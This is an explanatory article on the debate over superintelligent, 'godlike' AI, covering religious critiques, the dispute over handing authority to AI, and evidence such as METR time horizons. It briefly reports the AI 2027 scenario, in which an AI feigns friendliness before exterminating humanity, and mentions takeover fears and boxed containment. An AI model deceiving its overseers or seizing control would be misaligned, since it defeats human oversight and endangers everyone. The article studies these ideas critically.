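# The "machine god" debate: how believers and sceptics of advanced AI argue and call each other irrational

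## Who is arguing, and about what

The "machine god" debate is about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence, and whether the people who expect it to do so by a wide margin are thinking clearly. Many researchers, executives and writers hold that machines far more intelligent than any person may arrive within decades, and some say within a few years. Some of them look forward to this, while others fear that the machines will kill everyone. Both groups often describe what they expect in religious language. Their opponents use that language against them, calling the expectation a faith, a conspiracy theory or a sales pitch. The believers answer that the doubters are in denial.

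*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of powerful technologies, defines superintelligence a little less strictly, as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". People who expect superintelligence usually expect AGI to come first and speed up the remaining progress, since designing AI is itself a mental task.

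### The trouble with "AGI"

Researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Researchers drawing on psychology compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory; on that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. A much more demanding standard, "transformative AI", requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

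The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor". A forecast also depends on whether it refers to the first working system in a laboratory or to its effects on the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no great effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

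Two people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they define it differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites the 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. Both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny AGI will ever exist, while others, including Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, have suggested that a kind of it already does. Better definitions would resolve some of these disagreements, but not all. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

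### Two questions and four positions

A *believer* is someone who expects superintelligence within decades, whether they hope for it or fear it. A *sceptic* doubts that AI will become superintelligent, or that it will do so soon. A *critic* objects to how companies build, sell or use AI, and may hold any view about its future ability. For example, a critic might object to how much electricity a data centre uses and still expect superintelligence.

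A *doomer* thinks that AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The label is usually hostile. The Marketing AI Institute's *AI Boomers vs. Doomers* describes a post in which a podcast promoted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and claimed that "doomers" had frightened the public and it was "time to push back". Few people called doomers think doom is certain. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker's attack on such fears, cites estimates by the blogger Scott Alexander that put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Those odds are alarming, but they still make survival more likely than extinction.

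An *accelerationist* wants advanced AI built as fast as possible. One of the best known is Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulating technology and whose venture capital firm invests in it.

These labels answer two separate questions: how capable AI will become, and whether that would be good. Newspapers and debaters tend to treat them as one. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, sorts the participants by hope and fear into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. It has no category for people who think the machines will never be that powerful. It places Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has spent years calling the warnings of existential danger overblown, among the accelerationists, with the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

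Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, pointed out how much this hides. Most of the "optimists" whom journalists set against the doomers, in his view, do not expect superintelligence and then welcome it. They don't expect it at all. He calls them "normalizers", because they carry over to AI the opinions they already held about mobile phones, social media and cryptocurrency. Some normalizers are excited about start-ups and others worry about monopoly or racial bias, but they share the assumption that AI is one more product of Silicon Valley. Crossing the two questions keeps these people apart from the true enthusiasts:

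| | Mostly hopeful | Mostly worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects superintelligence within decades** | Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who expects a "singularity" around 2045 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity |
| **Doubts it, or doubts it will come soon** | Optimistic "normalizers": founders and investors who see AI as the next big product | Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worries more about lost jobs and disinformation |

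An accelerationist in a hurry to reach superintelligence belongs in the cell with Kurzweil. That accelerationist and Yudkowsky disagree about nearly everything that should happen next, but they share a belief about AI's abilities that Mitchell rejects. Mitchell and Yudkowsky both issue warnings, and might even support the same law, but they are warning about machines with different abilities. A 2023 public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat shows how confusing this gets. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the speakers by outlook, with two doomers, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, against LeCun and Mitchell. LeCun argued that AI would bring enormous benefits and that its problems were technical and could be solved by engineers. Mitchell questioned whether AI could become an existential threat in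 the near term, and thought the harms already under way were more important. LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team because the motion did not separate the question of AI's abilities from the question of outlook.

The grid is coarse because both questions admit of degrees. Wanting speed also does not settle the question of ability, since an investor can press for faster development of what they regard as ordinary software. Some sceptics lean towards neither hope nor worry. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming rivals to them. It argues that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". The journalist Derek Thompson regards the question of whether AI is a normal technology as the disagreement beneath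 most of the others. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) presents the sceptical case that new technologies normally inflate a bubble, destroy some jobs and go through a dangerous period before regulators catch up. Cars, he remarks, did not turn themselves into fighter jets, so a technology that redesigned itself, with each model building a better one, would not be normal.

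Traditional religious believers are another party, and their faith does not determine their place in the table. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardin's list of signatories includes the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Moore objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", so he evidently thinks people might build them. Another believer may hold that thought depends on an immortal soul and conclude that no machine will ever think. The mathematician Alan Turing called this the theological objection in 1950, and rejected it. A believer who accepts that a machine could outthink every human being may still consider it a grave mistake to call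 that machine a god.

### From the singularity to the backlash

The expectation is older than the systems people now argue about. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the event its best-known name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used *singularity* to mean a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working, because minds greater than ours are driving events. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his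 for thirty years.

The religious jibe came soon afterwards. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase MacLeod has denied coining. Many evangelical Christians believe that in the rapture Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* cites the line in describing the idea as transcendence without the mysticism. Others then turned the joke into an argument in talks and essays. The most cited is a 2016 talk in which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski likened belief in superintelligence to a religion.

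Few people took an interest in this until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions could talk to an AI system themselves. Within months Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose research had made such systems possible, were warning of danger. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter, organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The British magazine Prospect explained the affair as a clash between doomers and accelerationists, and the two words entered ordinary political talk.

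In April 2025 each side of the ability question got a text its supporters could rally around. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings a superintelligent AI pretends to be friendly, brings prosperity, and in 2030 exterminates humanity with biological weapons. At publication, the forecasters' single most likely year was 2027, though Pinker notes that their median estimates were somewhat later. That August OpenAI released GPT-5, which many commentators thought was a smaller advance than the company had led them to expect. Sceptics took it as a sign that progress was slowing, and believers accused the sceptics of denial.

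The argument grew louder again in 2026, and much of it came from people in neither intellectual camp. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028 at 60 percent. A graduation crowd booed a Florida property executive for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports the booing alongside a poll in which over 70 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and another in which only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about it. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of the year as local communities resisted them. People may join this backlash because AI seems too powerful or because it seems useless and expensive, and a poll about the pace of progress does not distinguish between these reasons. The older quarrel also continued. In the autumn Alexander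 challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and replied in print.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Much of the debate consists of people explaining why their opponents believe what they do. Suppose a father thinks his daughter is the best violinist in her school, and a neighbour says, "Of course he thinks so, he's her father." The neighbour is offering a *debunking explanation*, an account of why someone holds a belief, given as a reason to doubt it.

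The remark has some force. Fathers think this about daughters who play well and daughters who play badly, so the neighbour can learn almost nothing about the girl's playing from her father's conviction. But his conviction isn't evidence that she plays badly, since the best violinist in the school may well have a doting father too. If she has also won a competition whose judges had never met the family, the remark about fathers doesn't weaken that evidence. The neighbour has to listen to the children to find out who plays best.

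The same holds when a sceptic traces belief in superintelligence to a fear of death, or when a believer traces scepticism to wounded pride. If such an explanation is correct, it is a reason to give less weight to the other person's confidence, which can matter a good deal to people who cannot judge the technical evidence themselves and must decide whom to trust. But it cannot show that the belief is false, and anyone can explain an opponent's belief this way. According to eNCA, accelerationists who make their fortunes from AI accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Even if the accelerationists are in it for the money and the doomers are a front, that would not help settle how capable AI will become.

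## What people mean when they call AI a god

People call AI a god in at least five senses. A few worship it, or want to. Others forecast that it will have powers that religions attribute to gods. Many are only using a figure of speech. Some think people should hand important decisions to a machine wiser than themselves, which would give it a god's authority even if no one prayed to it. And some use the word to mock or accuse. Any of these speakers could say "They are building a god", and an argument that refutes one of them may not apply to the others.

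### Worship, forecast and figure of speech

The clearest case of worship is Way of the Future, a church founded in California in 2015 by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on Google's self-driving cars. He set it up as a non-profit religious corporation with himself as unpaid leader. Its stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church taught that an AI with a vastly superior mind could count as a deity, and that people who acknowledged this would live alongside it more harmoniously. Levandowski told the magazine Wired in 2017 that he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes, but he asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

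Some commentators suspected the church was a parody or a way of avoiding tax. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. The balance had not changed since 2017, so the congregation cannot have given much. He reopened the church in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a "spiritual connection" with AI. Even if he was right about the number, one small church is weak evidence about the researchers and executives who expect superintelligence and have never joined it.

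Forecasts of godlike power are much more common. *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed* (Metz, 2026), a New York Times report, quotes Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of new AI systems. Krishnan said that people in San Francisco "are matter-of-factly saying that they are looking to build a machine God" and that they are not joking. He did not name these people or say that he expected such a god himself.

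Jeremy Nixon did make the forecast himself. He used to work in Google's central AI lab, co-founded a San Francisco group house for AI researchers called AGI House, and now runs a company that is trying to automate the creation of AI. He expects AI to cure diseases soon because it has begun to solve mathematical problems that people had struggled with for decades. In practice, he thinks, it "will achieve the outcomes that many religions claim their deities" could achieve. His claim is about results and doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. Its weak point is the step from mathematics to medicine, because a computer can check a proof, but someone has to test a cure on patients.

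Metz writes that such beliefs are increasingly common among researchers in Silicon Valley, but he gives no count, and a house named after AGI attracts people who already take the idea seriously. To explain the belief, Nixon says he has met a generation of scientists who grew up on books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*, gave up on traditional religion, and saw AI as a more real and more powerful alternative.

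Geoffrey Hinton's use of "godlike" is harder to classify. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), a survey of religious language in the technology industry, quotes him telling the Associated Press, "It really is godlike." The present tense suggests he meant the AI of 2025, but his warnings mostly concern later machines, and the article does not explain which quality he considered godlike. He also made a prediction that lowers the status of humans without making the machines divine: religion will be in trouble if people create beings that think for themselves, because humans may then stop believing that God made them in his image.

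According to the same survey, Ray Kurzweil concedes that he considers AI his religion. He expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and he says this shapes how he thinks about his own life and work. In this picture, the people who merge with the machines gain the extraordinary powers, and there is no separate being for him to worship.

Sam Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky", which Fauria also quotes, is better understood as a metaphor. Altman used it in a November 2023 interview with the Financial Times to describe what OpenAI sells. He explained that ChatGPT and the company's other services were channels for a single product, intelligence. "In the sky" may suggest heaven, but, like "the cloud", it also suits a service delivered over the internet from computers that customers never see. Journalists can use religious language even more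 loosely. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) used "gods" figuratively for the chief executives of AI companies, under a picture of the Ten Commandments in binary code.

### Giving AI authority over people

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public over how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and on a slide, several years old, that had surfaced in a lawsuit. The slide described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

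Researchers say an AI is "in a box" when its makers keep it cut off from the outside world, so the slide oddly describes the same machine as both a ruler and a prisoner. Whoever wrote it may have been joking, and one slide is not enough to establish what a company's leaders believe.

The case for handing decisions to AI does not depend on the slide. According to Mills, people who hold this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Similarly, they argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop driving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made similar arguments about particular fields. In February 2026 he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.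 In November 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to human researchers. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

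Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, and added that only some of the people who expect it think it would be good. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that in Genesis God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

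Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is often desirable and would save many lives. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

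The distinction between governing and doing tasks answers the charge about free will, but it leaves out difficult cases in between, such as distributing an economy's resources, which seems closer to governing than to driving a car. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His rivals also have a stake in what they say, since they compete with Anthropic for customers, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of a handover is increasing public hostility to the technology.

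The word "god" is tempting here because of the scale of the authority AI would have and the worry that people could not take it back. Nobody in this dispute proposed to worship anything. A patient can leave a life-or-death decision to a surgeon without thinking the surgeon is divine.

### The word as an accusation

While promoting Meta's AI on a podcast in 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that competitors who speak of building "one true AI" sound "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". The jibe did not imply that he expected AI to remain weak, and by November 2026 his own head of AI was writing about the coming of superintelligence.

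Other people who make the accusation disagree about whether the companies could succeed. Max Tegmark, whose institute called for a pause in 2023, condemns "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". He fears that AI will become dangerously powerful, and he accuses the companies of hubris, pointing to Greek myths in which people who play at being gods come to a bad end. Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, thinks instead that the companies are fooling themselves, and describes them as priests and prophets trying to appease "the digital deity they imagine they've summoned". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, told Fauria that the builders' "fantastical thinking" resembles that of people who turn to cults when the future frightens them. Someone who hears only that AI companies are "trying to build God"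 cannot tell whether the speaker expects them to succeed.

### Comparing the forecast with God

Jewish, Christian and Muslim theologians have traditionally held that God knows everything, can do anything, is perfectly good, was never created and deserves worship. The forecasters claim much less for AI.

Believers' predictions about AI come closest to the theologians' God on knowledge. Kurzweil expects people merged with AI to have expertise in every field by 2045. Elon Musk expects the total intelligence of machines to reach at least millions of times that of living things, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese edition of an interview he gave to the American magazine Tablet. But an expert in every field would still not know everything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. That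 limit would apply to a more intelligent program too, but not to a God who knows everything.

The claims about AI's power are also large but finite. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines that within five to ten years AI could defeat most diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty. Christians credit God with making the universe and sustaining its laws. Even the most powerful machine in these forecasts needs electricity and has to obey those laws.

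The forecasters disagree about whether a superintelligence would be good. Musk's ideal is one that watches over humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects one to wipe humanity out, and his argument depends on the idea that something can be enormously powerful without being good. Even the optimists think engineers have to make a superintelligence good, whereas the God of traditional theology is necessarily good.

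Nobody claims that AI is uncreated, since the debate is about people creating it. Musk has even cast people as the gods instead, in a remark about Tesla's humanoid robots that gave IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) its title. Levandowski's church holds that AI deserves worship, but Hinton, Amodei and Yudkowsky do not.

A Greek god would be a better comparison. Zeus was far stronger than any mortal, but he had parents, was tricked by Prometheus, and was not reliably kind. Forecasters who call AI godlike usually mean that it will be far more powerful than people, a claim that evidence about AI's abilities can support or weaken. A sceptic who shows that no machine could be omniscient refutes a claim that few forecasters make. Forecasters are partly responsible for this confusion, because most people who hear the word "God" in English do not think of a being like Zeus.

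### Musk's prediction and the chatbot users

Musk made another prediction in the same interview, which Tablet released on 1 December 2026 as the first episode of a series called *God Coded*. He said some people will want to accept AI as a deity, because people are ready to worship practically anything. *Маск пошутил, что ИИ рано или поздно объявит себя богом* (Ilyukhin, 2026), an article on the Russian news site Vesti, reports the remark and an old joke that Musk told. In the joke, researchers keep building more intelligent machines and asking each one whether there is a God, until one answers that there is now. The joke resembles a very short story that Fredric Brown published in 1954.

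The prediction is about how people will behave, not how powerful AI will be. If people will worship practically anything, their worship of AI is not evidence of its capabilities. Way of the Future arguably fulfilled the prediction years before Musk made it. The joke, however, assumes a machine with godlike power. Musk holds a similar view, since he thinks humanity may turn out to be merely the program that starts up a superintelligence, though he says he is still on humanity's side.

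Some users already literally treat a chatbot as a god. In 2025 a woman told Rolling Stone that her partner had begun saying that ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God, sometimes that it was God, and then that he himself was God. This kind of reverence doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence, and ChatGPT was an ordinary commercial product. Neither sceptics nor believers can fairly cite such users as evidence, whether to explain why computer scientists expect powerful AI or to show that the AI is powerful.

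People can also defer to a chatbot on religion without worshipping it. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman warned against treating AI as a religious authority, after Musk's chatbot Grok had called Jesus the Son of God in answer to a user's request. Someone who came to believe in Christ because of Grok's answer would be treating the chatbot as a religious authority but not as a god.

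### The charge of idolatry

Many religious people would object to a machine god even if the machine could do everything its makers promise, because they consider it idolatry, the worship of something else in God's place. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, makes this charge. The note recognises that some scientists and futurists expect AGI, or even machines with superhuman abilities, and does not rule them out. It then describes people who have drifted away from religion and look to AI for meaning, and warns them that "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry".

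Psalm 115 ridicules idols that have mouths but do not speak, and eyes but do not see. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, says that AI may be more seductive than such idols because it does speak, or at least gives that illusion. But people designed it, trained it on what other people had written, and keep it running by their labour, so those who revere it are revering human work. The note concludes that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself", which becomes the slave of its own creation.

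A believer in superintelligence might reply that the note is wrong to call AI "a pale reflection of humanity", because a machine can surpass the people who made it, as chess programs did long ago. That may be a fair criticism of the phrase, but it does not answer the charge, because the Church holds that no created being deserves worship, however intelligent it is. Catholics believe that angels have intellects far superior to human ones, and the Church forbids worshipping them too.

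The note also warns against more than prayer, including turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, "with which to share existence and responsibilities". That comes close to the deference in the Axios dispute. A government that let an AI set its budget because it thought the AI wiser than any minister might fall under this warning even if nobody prayed to it. But a hospital that uses AI to help read X-rays is also sharing a responsibility, and the note welcomes AI as a tool that complements human intelligence. The difference is presumably whether people still treat the system as a tool and answer for what it does.

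### *Magnifica Humanitas* and its reception

Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He presented *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Much of the roughly 42,000-word letter is about subjects other than machine gods. Leo defends work as "a requirement of the human condition", for example, and warns against a future in which only a small part of society has a job. In National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’*, the philosopher Steven Umbrello sees the letter as continuing Francis's rejection of the "technocratic paradigm", a worldview that treats everything as an object to dominate.

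Leo uses the story of the Tower of Babel to warn against rivalling God, and Metz takes this as a warning to Silicon Valley. In Genesis, people who share a single language set out to build a tower that reaches the heavens, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. The builders are proud, but nothing in the story suggests that they are incompetent. God intervenes because otherwise nothing they plan will be beyond them. A reader can therefore accept Leo's comparison and still expect Silicon Valley's engineers to succeed.

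Leo's most forceful claim is that "so-called artificial intelligences" feel neither joy nor pain. They "do not undergo experiences, do not possess a body", and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He also acknowledges that developers do not design every detail of these systems. He calls present AI more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence grows. That leaves room to ask whether AI has developed anything that nobody planned.

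Christopher Olah, who spoke at the presentation, has spent his career on that question. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, which examines what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) notes that he calls himself an atheist, and National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* reports that a Vatican official acknowledged the invitation was unusual. Olah told the audience that researchers find structures in the models that resemble findings from human neuroscience, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease".

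Nixon thought that Olah was hinting at the opposite of what the pope had said, but both statements could be true. A state that "functionally" mirrors fear has some of the effects in the model that fear has in a person, perhaps making cautious answers more likely. Olah left open whether the model also feels anything, while Leo did not. The answer matters a great deal for how people ought to treat AI, but it has little bearing on whether AI could be a god. A machine that felt joy and grief would be more like a fellow creature, and a Catholic would have no more reason to worship it than to worship a neighbour.

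Olah also conceded that commercial incentives can pull researchers at leading labs away from doing the right thing. He concluded that the labs should not be left to steer AI alone, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*. Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI* quotes him asking religious communities, scholars and governments to do as Leo had done and "push events in a better direction".

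Metz found Silicon Valley's response to the encyclical fairly muted. Nixon believed the industry had noticed the event only because of Olah. He said the Church could not have a position on AI "because they don't understand it". The headline of LA Catholics' *Silicon Valley’s reaction to pope’s encyclical* (2026) quotes the remark "I don't think it's on their radar". Most of those who responded talked about policy. Sacks, the former White House adviser, asked how anyone would stop governments from using their new powers over AI for censorship and surveillance. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, welcomed Leo's call to share AI's patents, data and infrastructure widely. National Catholic Reporter's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman* reports that Gates also praised the letter. In *‘The Grand Humbling’*, Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, listed Dean Ball among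 the letter's attackers and Vice President JD Vance among its admirers, and complained that the men who own AI had said nothing.

In a 2025 post, Leo wrote that technological innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and urged people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. The post suggests that he does not oppose building AI as such. The technology investor Marc Andreessen mocked it, according to TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford.

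Very little of this response dealt with idolatry. Nixon's circle came closest when they met at AGI House on the evening of the presentation to discuss the encyclical. They wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem", the holy city that descends from heaven at the end of the Bible. Nixon called AI and its capabilities "something analogous to the Second Coming". He seems to have meant this as praise, but a Catholic could see it as a very clear example of what the Vatican was warning about.

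### Misdirected worship and false belief

Newport sides with the pope against Silicon Valley, but secular sceptics and the Church object to different things. Sceptics say the belief in a godlike machine is false because no such machine exists and none is coming, or at least not soon. The Church's objection is that the worship is misdirected, whatever the machine can do.

The Church's objection to worshipping AI does not depend on what AI can do. If AI achieves everything Nixon expects, the sceptic will have been wrong, but the Church's objection will stand. It will probably become more urgent, since a machine that cured cancer would attract more devotion than one that writes emails. If progress stopped tomorrow, the sceptic would be right about the machines, but a congregation that went on praying to one would still be committing idolatry, just as the Israelites did in Exodus when they worshipped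 a golden calf that never did anything.

Tests of AI's abilities and error rates can therefore count for or against the sceptic, but they cannot show what deserves worship. A reader who does not believe in God has little reason to accept the charge of idolatry as it stands. The secular version of the charge is that people should not give up their judgement to something they have made. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they agree with this, but they disagree about what it requires.

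The charge of idolatry also does not fit many of the people who use the word "godlike". Hinton told Fauria that he wants the public to understand the risks of AI so that voters will press politicians to act. He may be wrong about how powerful the machines will become, but he is warning people about them rather than worshipping them.

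## How far the evidence supports claims of godlike ability

People who predict a machine with the powers of a god are usually compressing a longer argument, which has four steps:

1. AI beats human experts at tasks with checkable answers.
2. AI does AI research by itself.
3. Each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.
4. The resulting AI has so much power over the physical world that people could fairly call it godlike.

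Someone can accept the first of these steps and reject the rest. A person who gives each step an 80 percent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That figure covers only the fast route to superintelligence. Human researchers might still reach it more slowly, even if AI never speeds up its own development.

### Mathematics and programming

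On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis puts a very tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he says that Claude supplied an essential idea near the end. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof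 the next day. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), nobody has yet written a complete explanation for human readers, so mathematicians don't fully understand why the hypothesis is true.

A sceptic cannot easily dismiss this result as hype, because the outcome of a Lean check does not depend on who wrote the proof or on their commercial motives. But the result came from a collaboration in which an expert chose the direction.

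OpenAI gave its own model much less help. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Progress on 372 research problems would be an exceptional lifetime's work for a human mathematician, but it was only about 9 percent of the problems the model was given. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

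Programming offers a more systematic measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in its basic form is

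p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at one-hour tasks eight times in nine and at 64-hour tasks one time in nine. The horizon measures a skilled person's working time, and the model usually takes much less.

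Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

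The trend is more reliable than any single number in it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them rather than timing them. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

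Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This weakens the case for reading the early part of METR's chart as steady progress. The case for the recent part is less affected, because difficulty increased steadily with human time above 30 minutes.

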